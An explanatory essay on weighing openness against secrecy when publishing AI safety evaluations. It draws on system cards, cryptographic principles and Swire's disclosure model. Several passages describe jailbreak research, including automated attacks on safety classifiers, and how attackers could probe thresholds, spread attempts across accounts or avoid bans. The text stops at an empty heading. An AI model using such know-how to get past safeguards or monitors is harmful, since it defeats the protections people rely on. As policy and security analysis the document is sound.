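# Publishing AI safety evaluations and their weaknesses without helping attackers

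## What a safety evaluation contains and who reads it

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does harm or helps someone else do it, and how well the measures against that harm work. Developers run most of these tests, usually before a model's general release, and government institutes and independent researchers run others. Some tests cover misuse, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Others check for false statements or bias against groups of people. Large developers publish results in a system card, a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. People disagree about how much detail that report should include, because criminals can download it too.

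In the 2026 preview system card for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reported the recall of the automated monitors that scan conversations for dangerous biology and cyberattacks. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the monitors flag. It was 94.8% for biology and 81.6% for cyber, so the monitors missed about one biology case in twenty and nearly one cyber case in five. The test set was deliberately hard, with many borderline conversations, so these are not miss rates for ordinary traffic. OpenAI published the percentages and a short description of the test set, but not the test cases. It called its account of the safeguards a public summary of an internal report, whose further details were "not suitable for public disclosure (such as information potentially useful to attackers)". Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such an omission protects the public or the company.

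### How safeguards work

A safeguard, or guardrail, is any measure meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help. Developers use several together because they assume each will sometimes fail.

In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. Improving one tends to worsen the other. On OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its family, responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe requests, slightly below the 95.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. But it refused far fewer harmless questions and handled 98.9% of all harmless questions properly, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5.

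Safety classifiers are separate AI models that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may do. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for instance, but not the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. In OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6, a fast classifier first checks only whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model sorts the answer by type of threat and blocks the high-risk types. On the two stronger models, classifiers also track patterns in the network's internal activity as it generates an answer, and can pause generation while another check runs.

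OpenAI also monitors accounts. If an account is flagged often enough, the company may review it, restrict it or ban the user. OpenAI hypothesizes that somebody building a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. If that is right, even a filter that misses some harmful content would make the attacker lose time and accounts, and a single harmful answer matters less than a method for getting hundreds of them.

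### How an evaluation tests them

Evaluators collect harmful requests, often wrapped in a jailbreak, a prompting technique for getting past a model's safeguards. They send the requests to a model and score each answer by a stated rule. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the safeguard fails by that rule. Anthropic tested its first constitutional classifiers by generating 10,000 jailbreak prompts and running them against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

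Such a number means little without the rule used to produce it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers tested a later version for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. To count, an attack had to draw answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. None did in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its faults. That is a strong result, but an attack that got full answers to seven of the eight questions would not have counted.

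The choice of prompts matters as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports refusal rates of 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.3% for the newer Astra on a fixed set of high-risk biology jailbreaks. OpenAI had used attacker models to write the prompts specifically to beat its earlier models, and it ran the test with the production classifiers switched off, so a reader who saw only Sol's figure would wrongly think Sol defenceless.

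An attacker who fails can try again, so OpenAI also runs tests that a model passes only if it withstands all *n* attempts. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 63% for a 1% success rate and a hundred attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so someone who repeats one failed trick succeeds less often than this formula implies, while someone who learns from each refusal succeeds more often. Security researchers call an attack adaptive when its author designs it against a particular defence, knowing or learning how that defence works.

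Testers' findings also depend on how much of the system they can see. Testers with black-box access see only its responses, while those with white-box access can also see its weights and internal design. The private firms that OpenAI engaged to attack Astra had an intermediate level of access, which included feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked them.

An evaluation that reports only a refusal rate is incomplete. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should report what a model can do without its safeguards as well as how it behaves with them. A model with no dangerous abilities may be safe to release even if it doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests. A dangerous model that refuses reliably may be safe on the developer's own servers but unsafe as an open-weight model, because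 anyone can download its parameters and the developer can't recall or patch the released copies.

### What a developer could disclose

The table lists what an evaluation produces, roughly from the least to the most useful to an attacker.

| Item | What it consists of | What an attacker could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result | The overall finding, such as a recall or attack success rate | That failures exist, and roughly how often |
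| Method | The kind of test, the model tested, the effort spent | Which approaches testers have already tried |
| Scoring rule | What counts as a failure | Where the developer draws the line |
| Example item | One or a few test prompts | A sample of what experts consider dangerous |
| Full test set | Every prompt, with any reference answers | A catalogue of dangerous questions to practise on |
| Design of the defence | The layers, their order, how the developer trained them | A plan for an adaptive attack |
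| Thresholds | The score that triggers a block, or the flags that trigger a ban | How far one can go unnoticed |
| Known weakness | A kind of request or situation in which the safeguard fails | Where to aim |
| Working exploit | The actual prompt or procedure that gets through | A ready-made bypass, until someone fixes it |

The order is approximate, because an item's content can move it up or down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* on biology evaluations that developers publish one example question from a benchmark, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed. It also warns that a high-level finding, though normally harmless, may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a new biological threat.

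The amount of detail reported about a single item also varies. For ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, VentureBeat reported separate recall figures for the two stages of OpenAI's monitor: 96% for the topic classifier and 84% for the reasoning model behind it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the combined performance of the two stages. Separate figures help engineers see which component needs work, but also help attackers decide which one to concentrate on.

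A public report can disclose a known weakness by giving only the outcome of the test. The GPT-5.5 system card says that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. It took six hours of expert work to develop. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final setup because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration error. The card also says that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from separate campaigns by external red-teamers. Customers can learn from this how much expert work the attack took and that AISI could not confirm the fix, but the card gives no hint of how the jailbreak worked.

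The GPT-5.6 card has a similar passage. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks and tried the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of them, against 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after repairs, though the second figure covers only that one attack.

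### Who reads it

Users want to know whether they can rely on the product. Most will read no more than a summary. OpenAI wrote one for Astra, the seven-point *Safety overview* (2026), which is shorter than the full card and the unpublished internal report. Organisations that buy AI systems read further. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) describe adopters who use system cards to set their own controls, and they think the description of a system's limitations and known biases is perhaps the most actionable part. A company that knows where a model fails can assign a human reviewer to those cases.

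Regulators need enough information to decide whether a model should be on the market and under what restrictions, but they often get less. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta's public account of its weapons-related tests on Llama 3.1 consisted of a single sentence, which did not make clear whether Meta had tested the model with or without safeguards. Government testers can get much more information when a developer cooperates. For example, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its biology safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning traces of its safety monitors.

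Researchers want to repeat the test and compare it with others, so they need the method, the scoring rule and, ideally, the whole test set. Rival developers want all of these and the design of the defence, to protect their own models or to catch up. They also have a motive to train on a published test so that they score well on it.

Which information helps a malicious reader depends mostly on the reader's skill. An unskilled misuser can do little with an architecture diagram and wants a working exploit or, failing that, confirmation that something is possible. A skilled attacker may need only the design, a threshold or a hint of where the safeguard is weak to build the rest. OpenAI plans for both. Its biology threat model ranges from novices reproducing a known pathogen to experts, and its cyber threat model includes criminal groups, terrorists and mid-tier states, as well as small, poorly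 funded groups that attack whatever is unprotected.

### The harms of publication

The most obvious harm is that a publication helps someone bypass a safeguard. The lower half of the table is most relevant to this harm, and the damage depends on whether the developer can fix the fault before anyone exploits it.

Publication can also draw attention to a dangerous use that people had not considered or had thought was beyond their ability. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an attention hazard and names it alongside information hazards, the risks that arise from the spread of true information. A headline result can draw attention without any technical detail, and even a perfectly secure safeguard on one model does not stop a reader from trying the idea on another.

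The remaining harm is to the test itself. Once questions and answers circulate, they end up in training data, even if nobody intends harm. A later model may then score well because it has already seen the material, which misleads people who trust the score. OpenAI suspects this happened with Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different, publicly documented flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI built a second version of the test using only flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. For its jailbreak tests, it took half the prompts from an attacker model that had not been used in training. Both methods resemble a held-out test set, whose questions are kept secret so that nobody can train a model on them.

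### Openness and secrecy

The case for openness starts with a conflict of interest, since a developer grades its own work and profits from a good result. Outsiders who have the method can repeat a test, compare it with others, notice when a result looks better than it should, and correct errors. When OpenAI used SEC-bench Pro, an external test of how well models find software flaws, it found that the public grading program could not reliably trace a flaw to its source, and it reported an improvement to the maintainer. No outsider could have done this if the grader had been secret. Bowen and colleagues add that vague results do not help policymakers, and they want developers to give governments the full details when security prevents publication. Many security engineers would go further and cite Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about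 it except the key. Anthropic, for example, has published the general design of its classifiers.

The case for secrecy is that publication can't be undone, whereas a withheld detail can be released later if it turns out to be harmless. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends sharing details more widely only when there is high confidence that this won't create a hazard, and it sorts evaluation details into tiers by audience. OpenAI withholds its biological threat scenarios from the public for this reason, though it has shown them to selected third parties. There is also some evidence that withheld material would be useful to attackers. When OpenAI's red-teamers tested Astra, they had access to the model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning) and to the internal safeguard policies. The company says this gave them a significant advantage and made jailbreaks easier to find than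 they would be from the model's responses alone. An attacker who obtained the same policies would presumably share some of that advantage.

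## Whether secrecy protects an AI safeguard

A developer that withholds the design of a safeguard relies on attackers not learning it some other way. Military cryptographers stopped relying on secret designs in the nineteenth century, and computer security experts later adopted their reasoning. That reasoning applies only partly to AI, because a cipher has a secret key and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for a chatbot's safeguards.

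### Public designs and small secrets

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. Under the rule now named after him, a cipher must not depend on secrecy, and its capture by the enemy must cause no trouble. Another rule requires that correspondents be able to change the key at will. A cipher's design is hard to keep secret because clerks learn it, factories build machines for it, and sooner or later the enemy captures one. The key is a short piece of information that selects one of the scramblings the design allows. Few people need to hold it, and they can replace it the same day if it leaks.

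In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon defined a cipher mathematically as a set of reversible transformations. The key *i* selects one of them, *T<sub>i</sub>*, which turns the message *M* into the encrypted text *E* = *T<sub>i</sub>M*. A system with only one possible key has no secrecy, because the enemy can reverse the transformation. The protection comes from the other keys the sender could have chosen. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

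Shannon assumed that the enemy "knows the system being used", a phrase that became Shannon's maxim. He expected the objection that real codebreakers often don't know the system, and replied that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run because the enemy should be expected to find out eventually. He also pointed out that the enemy's ignorance of the design in effect adds only a little to the key. If the enemy thinks any of eight designs equally likely, keeping the design secret amounts to having a three-bit key (2<sup>3</sup> = 8) that is very hard to change, whereas modern ciphers commonly use keys of 128 bits or more.

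In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the idea from ciphers to computers in general, as a design principle they called open design. Protection mechanisms "should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers" but on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Friday Star Wars*, 2005). When the mechanism is separate from the key, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check it too.

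*Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that cryptographers keep secrets but are choosy about which ones they rely on. It gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. First, different people can use different keys at different times, so a leak does limited damage. Second, if a machine generates the keys at random, one can calculate how much work it takes to guess one, but not how long an enemy will need to guess a design.

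### What hiding a design achieves

Keeping a design secret gives some protection. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that this intuition is technically correct. If engineers build the best defences they know and tell nobody how the system works, an attacker has to work that out before looking for weaknesses. Secrecy would make no difference only if the system were perfectly secure, and nobody knows how to build such a system.

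Hall and colleagues object to relying on secrecy. A weakness exists whether or not anyone has published an attack, so hiding it doesn't stop a malicious person from finding it. Secrecy also leaves the system's owner feeling safer than they should. Hall and colleagues add that, in security researchers' experience, secrecy tends to make designs worse over the years.

The anonymisation of personal data shows the danger of untested confidence. Around the turn of the century, companies and public bodies released supposedly anonymous records, including Netflix viewing histories and census data. Some experts doubted early on that the records were anonymous, but the publishers took those doubts seriously only after researchers had identified real individuals in the data. By then, nobody could take it back. The data was public, so this isn't strictly an example of a secret defence. But a secret defence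 is more likely than a public one to be untested, so its owner can stay overconfident for longer.

Hall and colleagues emphasize publishing a threat model, a statement of which attackers a system is and isn't meant to withstand. They don't want developers to publish every detail. A developer could say, for instance, that its safeguards should stop a novice with a handful of accounts but not a state that has stolen the model's weights. Customers would learn a lot from this statement without attackers learning more than a little about how to get past the safeguards. The overall argument rests on the history of security rather than on measurements of AI safeguards, so it supports a presumption against relying on secrecy, and the particulars of AI could still overturn that presumption.

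### Looking for the key

If an AI safeguard has a key, the developer should be able to keep it secret and replace it easily, and an attacker shouldn't be able to infer it from the system's responses. The last requirement can be hard to meet because every response may reveal something about the key. Shannon showed that ciphers have this problem. When a cipher swaps each letter of ordinary English for another, fifteen letters of intercepted text usually have many possible solutions, but fifty usually have only one, even though there are 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> possible keys.

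The table applies these requirements to four things that developers commonly keep to themselves.

| Candidate | Can it stay secret? | Can the developer replace it cheaply? | Can an attacker infer it from responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, on well-guarded servers, until a theft or a release | No, a new model needs new training | Hardly, but most jailbreaks don't require them |
| Thresholds for blocking or banning | Yes, few people need to know them | Yes, but only a few values are workable | Roughly, with enough attempts |
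| Filter rules | Not for long, since staff, contractors and testers work with them | In part, but the main prohibitions can't change | Largely, because refusals show where the line runs |
| Held-out test prompts | Yes, if few people handle them | No, experts must write new ones | No, the live system doesn't use them |

A model's weights make a poor secret key because they are what needs protecting. A thief who gets them can run the model without the developer's filters and monitors, and the developer can't respond by issuing new weights as an army would issue new keys. Keeping the weights secret is still sensible, but it doesn't stop anyone from jailbreaking the model through its ordinary chat window.

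Keeping a threshold secret looks more promising, since an engineer can change it in minutes, but only a narrow range of values is usable. If the developer sets the threshold too low, the classifier blocks chemistry homework, and if too high, it lets weapons questions through. An attacker therefore knows roughly where it lies before sending any messages. If the attacker could also see the classifier's score, each well-chosen attempt could halve the remaining range, and ten would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width (2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024). Most products show only whether they answered, which slows the search considerably and is a good reason not to display scores.

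Filter rules are hard to keep secret. A developer can reword its policy and retrain its classifiers, as Anthropic can by editing its "constitution", but everyone knows that any sensible policy will still forbid help with nerve agents. Only the treatment of borderline cases remains hidden, and users discover that by asking borderline questions.

Held-out prompts are the easiest to keep secret and the hardest to infer, but keeping them secret protects only the test score, not the safeguard. Hall and colleagues note that people tend to game a metric once they know it decides something, so publishing a system's full details can make it less useful for its purpose. They see this as a real difference from computer security research, where they know of no good parallel.

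None of the four would be a key in Kerckhoffs's sense even without the practical difficulties. With a cipher, the sender and receiver have the key and the eavesdropper doesn't. A public chatbot gives a person planning an attack the same access as a student, so the safeguard has to rely on the request and the pattern of use. A real key exists only where the developer checks who its customers are and gives some of them, such as a vaccine laboratory, a less restricted version. The laboratory's login is then the key, and the developer can revoke it. But it protects only the additional capabilities, and anyone can still attack the public version.

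So developers mostly have to rely on the sort of secret that cryptographers try to avoid. CITP notes that armies are often in this position. For example, a navy hides a troopship's route across an ocean because encryption can't protect a ship. Hiding the route is sensible, but the navy has to consider how long it will stay secret and how many ships will have to use it.

### Swire's model

Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, examined this question in a draft paper, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), and in a 2004 article. He asked why programmers say "there is no security through obscurity" while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships", when both groups presumably understand their own work.

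*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), according to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, bases the choice between secrecy and openness on how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Military secrecy makes sense when attackers would gain a lot and defenders little. Openness makes sense in the opposite case, which open-source programmers assume is normal. If both would gain a lot, it may be best to share the information within a limited group. If neither would, the information may as well be public.

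Swire uses the example of a pit covered with leaves to explain why openness so often works better in computer security. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it is much less likely to catch the second, especially if the first survived and told others where it was. The pit's value as a hidden defence therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and how easily they share what they learn. Swire combines these factors into a single measure, which is how closely each attack resembles a first-time attack.

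Computer systems usually face repeated attacks, because each probe takes almost no effort. The US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its systems when Swire wrote his draft. Hackers also share what they learn, so a trick that has to fool thousands of them won't last. Swire compares them to video-game players, who post the solution to a difficult level online almost as soon as a game comes out.

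But Swire finds two exceptions that are relevant to AI. One is surveillance. A trespasser discovers a hidden pit by falling into it but can walk past a hidden camera without noticing it. Swire therefore thinks that firewalls and packaged software may benefit from open designs, while intrusion detection and wiretaps should generally stay secret, at least on security grounds. The other is that knowledge often spreads more slowly than expected. The security experts he interviewed said that many attackers follow a script step by step, and if a step fails, they don't understand why and can't fix it.

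A defender can also change its defences unpredictably, so that what attackers learned from earlier attempts no longer helps them. Swire suggests shipping software in many slightly different versions, so that a virus that infects one copy may fail on the next. He acknowledges drawbacks, since changed software can interact badly with other programs and users dislike change. A developer could similarly train several classifiers and pick one at random for each conversation. This would help less against an attacker who can keep starting new conversations. If a jailbreak gets past only one of ten classifiers, an attacker who tries it in ten conversations still has about a 65% chance of meeting that classifier at least once (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>).

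The model's weak point is that someone has to estimate how much attackers learn. Shostack (2004) thinks this is harder than Swire allows (*Swire on Disclosure*). A defender who believes a secret will hold for weeks may make bad decisions if it holds for only a day, and outsiders can't easily tell how well the underground trade in vulnerabilities works. Swire agreed in his reply that the estimate was often hard. This is a serious difficulty for AI developers because the person making the estimate usually works for the company that wants to keep the secret.

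### Two chatbots

Attacking a chatbot that answers unlimited queries from anonymous users is nearly the opposite of a first-time attack. Attackers face no penalty for failed attempts, can learn from every answer or refusal, and can post any jailbreak they find. At a 1% success rate, a hundred attempts give the 63% chance calculated earlier, and a program can make them within an hour. Hiding the design of the filters might turn a day's work into a week's, but it won't do much more.

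If the chatbot bans an account after five flags and the monitor flags every failed attempt, an attacker with one account gets five attempts and a 4.9% chance of success. Getting back to a hundred attempts takes twenty accounts. If the monitor misses nearly one attempt in five, as OpenAI's did on its deliberately hard cyber cases, each account lasts for about six attempts instead of five. How hard it is to get a new account matters far more. The ban is only a nuisance if an email address is enough, but if each account requires a verified identity or a company's payment details, twenty may be more than a small group can get.

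Secrecy helps protect this second chatbot. An attacker who knows that the fifth flag triggers the ban can stop at four, while one who doesn't know has to stop earlier or risk losing the account. The monitor is more like Swire's hidden camera than his pit, as long as it stays hidden, but the developer exposes it by acting on it. Swire describes a similar dilemma from the Second World War, drawing on Neal Stephenson's novel *Cryptonomicon*. If the Allies rerouted a convoy every time a decoded message revealed a submarine, the Germans would realise that their cipher had failed, but leaving convoys on course meant that people drowned. Banning an attacker at once shows them which message triggered the ban, while waiting lets a possibly dangerous conversation continue. Refusing to give reasons also harms honest users, who can't contest a ban that nobody explains.

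Bans are also less effective at stopping people from copying a jailbreak than from discovering one. Finding a new jailbreak may take hundreds of attempts, but a novice who copies a working one from a forum needs only one and may never reach the fifth flag. To stop copying, the developer has to rely on noticing the jailbreak and closing it. Even a small change to the safeguard may then defeat the copyist, who is in the same position as Swire's script-follower at step 23.

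### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Swire was writing about software, and some programmers disagreed with him even there. Dave Aitel (2004), in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, a reply on the Full Disclosure mailing list, objected that researchers look for flaws in their own copy of a program, not by attacking somebody else's computer. Because they control that copy entirely and can reset it as often as they like, he argued, traps and lockouts inside the program don't matter. He acknowledged that web applications were one of the few exceptions, because the program runs on another person's machine.

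His distinction now separates two kinds of AI model. A chatbot on the developer's servers is the exception, because the developer can limit and monitor its use and ban users. An open-weight model is the ordinary case, because attackers can try it a million times unobserved and look inside it. It has no usage thresholds or bans to keep secret. The developer might still keep quiet about a particular flaw, since people don't learn where to look just by having the weights. But it can use the time it gains only to fix the next model and warn those who run the current one, because it can't repair copies already downloaded.

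Even when a safeguard runs on the developer's servers, it fails differently from ordinary software. A typical software bug is a mistake in particular lines of code. The same input triggers it every time, and someone can fix it by correcting those lines. A classifier has an error rate, and there may be no single fault to conceal. An attacker who knows only that the classifier sometimes fails can keep trying until it does. A published error rate therefore reveals less than a description of a software bug.

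Repairs to AI models are also less certain than repairs to software. OpenAI's fixes for the cyber jailbreak of its own model may have left the underlying weakness in place. Retraining may leave close variants of an attack working, or make the model refuse more harmless requests. A software company can usually publish a flaw after fixing it and expect little harm to those who install the fix. An AI developer that does the same may give attackers a good starting point for the next attack. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion, which draws on Jeff Kaufman's work, that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security because weaknesses in both are hard to fix. Swire's model also favors secrecy for any flaw that nobody can repair. He notes that the best codebreakers could at times read anything the best codemakers sent. Disclosing a weakness during those periods would have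 helped only the enemy.

One of the best arguments for openness, however, does not apply to a hosted chatbot. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Outlook, millions of people need to install the patch, and Microsoft cannot tell them all without also telling hackers. Swire concludes that disclosure is most useful when defenders are numerous, scattered and not under a common command. The developer of a hosted chatbot can change its own servers overnight without telling anyone.

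Keeping a weakness secret works only if no other developer's model has the same weakness. One jailbreak may work on several vendors' models, since they are trained on similar text and taught to refuse in similar ways. If it does, a company that quietly repairs its own product leaves its competitors' customers exposed. Attackers can also practise on the least protected model before they try the best protected one, and a ban by one company won't stop them. How often attacks transfer in this way has to be measured, but a developer that relies on bans to limit attempts should at least find out whether attackers can practise on other companies' models.

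### When secrecy is worth having

Jonathan Wilkins, in an opinion piece for the news site CyberScoop, defends obscurity as an additional layer in systems that are already in use. He argues that auditors should get the full details, because their time is better spent finding new weaknesses than getting past layers that exist to slow an attacker down or raise an alarm. That seems right for AI as well. A developer could test whether secrecy is an additional layer or the only one by having one team attack the safeguard with an ordinary customer's access and another attack it knowing the design, rules and thresholds. If the first team succeeds in 2% of attempts and the second in 3%, secrecy adds a little protection. If the second team succeeds in 60%, the safeguard depends on those details never leaking.

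Secrecy is most useful when a safeguard has already held up against people who knew how it worked. It is also more useful if each attempt takes a lot of money or effort, the responses reveal little, and the developer can change the secret quickly after a leak. The threshold for banning users on a service with verified accounts meets these conditions reasonably well, as does a newly found jailbreak while engineers are working on a fix. The jailbreak should be kept secret only until a set date, though, because otherwise the fix may never come.

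If attackers can query a system for free and without limit, or download its weights, the developer should assume they will learn whatever they can from its behaviour. Secrecy gives false confidence in these cases. It also gives false confidence when only people who profit from the product have examined the safeguard, because an absence of known failures may mean that nobody independent has looked.

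## How much an attacker gains from publication

Publishing a weakness helps an attacker only if it lets them carry out an attack they couldn't otherwise have carried out, or carry one out sooner. The gain ranges from a few days, for someone who would have found the weakness the next week, to the whole attack, for someone who would never have found it. Estimating the harm therefore means comparing what attackers can do after publication with what they would have managed without it.

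### A rough formula

The comparison can take the form of a multiplication:

*G* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) × *N* × *H* × *T*

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that one attacker succeeds in a given month with the published information, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the same probability without it. *N* is the number of attackers, *H* is the average harm from one success, and *T* is the number of months until someone fixes the weakness. *G* is the expected extra harm from publication. It covers only the attackers' half of Swire's model, so a developer still has to weigh it against what defenders gain.

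The figures below are invented. They describe two jailbreaks that let fraudsters use a chatbot to write scam messages.

| Invented figures | Easily rediscovered jailbreak | Jailbreak that takes months to find |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly chance of success without publication | 45% | 1% |
| Monthly chance of success with publication | 50% | 50% |
| Attackers | 200 | 200 |
| Harm per success | $1,000 | $1,000 |
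| Months until a fix | 2 | 2 |
| Extra successes | 20 | 196 |
| Extra harm | $20,000 | $196,000 |

After publication, the two jailbreaks are equally easy to use. Publishing the second does about ten times as much harm because so few people would have found it on their own.

Modest changes to the assumptions can reverse the order. Suppose the developer describes the second jailbreak but withholds the working prompt, so that an attacker's monthly chance of success is only 5%. The extra harm falls to $16,000, which is less than for the easy jailbreak. Or suppose news coverage of the easy jailbreak attracts 400 fraudsters who had never thought of using the chatbot. Successes would rise from 90 a month (45% of 200) to 300 (50% of 600), and the extra harm over two months would be $420,000. This is the attention hazard that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. It weakens the case for publishing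 a jailbreak on the grounds that anyone could have found it, since many people weren't looking for one.

The time until a fix, *T*, can matter as much as the probabilities. If the developer repairs the fault before publishing, *T* and the gain are both zero for that exact jailbreak, though close variants may still work. With an open-weight model, *T* is as long as people keep using the downloaded copies.

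It also helps to estimate the gain separately for each kind of attacker. Novices may be unable to use a technical paper, and a well-funded state team may find the weakness without it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use the paper but not to find the weakness on their own.

The hardest number to estimate is *p*<sub>0</sub>, because once a paper is public, nobody can observe what attackers would have done without it. Researchers can estimate it roughly by giving testers different amounts of information and comparing the results.

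### Knowing that a defence exists

The least a developer can disclose about a defence is that it exists. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) calculated how much knowing this helps people who attack image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "dog" and "cat". The attacker changes a picture too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the program choose the wrong category.

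In this study, the attacker can't experiment on the target, so they prepare the altered picture on a substitute model of their own and submit it once. In a longer version of the paper (2025), the researchers explain that they chose this setting partly because a developer can limit queries, which largely stops attackers who need many attempts. Some image classifiers are specially trained or otherwise protected against altered pictures, so the attacker has to choose between a protected substitute and an unprotected one.

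The researchers ran nine attacks across 181 models. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, protected models misclassified an average of 14.8% of pictures when the attacks were prepared on unprotected substitutes, and 20.4% when they were prepared on protected ones. The models misclassify about 12% with no attack, so using protected substitutes made the attacks' own contribution 3.2 times as large, raising it from 2.5 to 8.1 percentage points.

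But that factor is the benefit of practising on the right kind of model, and an attacker may be able to guess the right kind. On the CIFAR-10 averages, protecting the model is better for the defender whichever kind the attacker practises on. It reduces the share of pictures misclassified from 77.4% to 14.8% if the attacker practises on an unprotected substitute, and from 25.3% to 20.4% if the substitute is protected. An attacker who works this out will assume that the target is protected and learn nothing from an announcement that it is.

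Fenaux and colleagues measured how much the announcement itself helps an attacker by comparing two games. In a Nash game, both sides choose without seeing the other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. The attacker's gain from the information is the difference between its expected results in the two games. An attacker limited to one method gained an average of 0.46 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. An attacker that could also pick the best of the nine methods gained nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

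Fenaux and colleagues conclude that revealing even the existence of safeguards can make a model less secure. Their figures support this, but the effect is very small. It would probably be smaller still for a commercial chatbot, because everyone already assumes it has safeguards and a single refusal confirms it. The study doesn't show what happens if a developer also explains how the safeguards work.

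### Knowing how the defence works

People who propose a defence often test it against existing attacks, and it may do well simply because nobody designed those attacks to beat it. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested a set of published defences for image classifiers with attacks adapted to each one, and most of the defences failed.

Seven years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for twelve language-model defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model will read. Stronger adaptive attacks again got past defences whose designers had presented them as effective. A developer who reads only a defence's original test results is therefore likely to overestimate how well it works.

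The difference between the original result and the re-test doesn't measure the attacker's gain from publication, because the re-testers differed from the original testers in more than what they knew. They specialised in breaking defences, wanted to break these ones, and could put as much work into each as it needed. Some of the defences might have failed against the same people without any description of the design. The re-tests show that *p*<sub>1</sub> is high for an expert with a full account of the defence, but *p*<sub>0</sub> is still unknown. To measure it, the same experts would have to attack the same defences without the papers.

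### An attack that needed almost no inside knowledge

In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which gives some idea of what skilled people can do without that information. It describes an automated attack whose only feedback from each attempt was whether the system had blocked the input. The attack had no access to the classifier's scores or weights.

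AISI used the attack against the classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against biological misuse. Human red-teamers had found only one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of testing an earlier version of that system. AISI then asked the model harmful questions that it hadn't used while developing the attack, and scored each answer by whether it contained specific technical details. The average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% when AISI added basic prompting techniques. The attack took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330. Against the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5, the average score was 75.6%, and the attack took about 800,000 queries and cost about $210.

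These prices make the attack look more accessible than it was. AISI had already spent months on research and development, and the $330 covers only running the finished program. The attack also needed a separate, simpler jailbreak, made by a person, to get past the model's own refusals. AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it says repeated flags would probably have gotten a standard account banned.

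A rough calculation shows how much the exemption matters. Suppose one query in a hundred drew a flag, which is probably far too low a rate, and the developer banned each account after five flags, as in the earlier example. The 660,000 queries would produce 6,600 flags and use up 1,320 accounts. Few criminal groups could obtain that many accounts if each one needed a verified identity.

The result suggests that *p*<sub>0</sub> is well above zero for a team with AISI's skills, enough time and no bans to worry about. The testers knew the general design of Anthropic's classifiers because Anthropic had published it, but their attack relied on the system's reactions and would presumably have worked without that publication. For most other attackers, the main obstacle was the months of research, and AISI had to decide how much of that research to publish.

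### What AISI published and withheld

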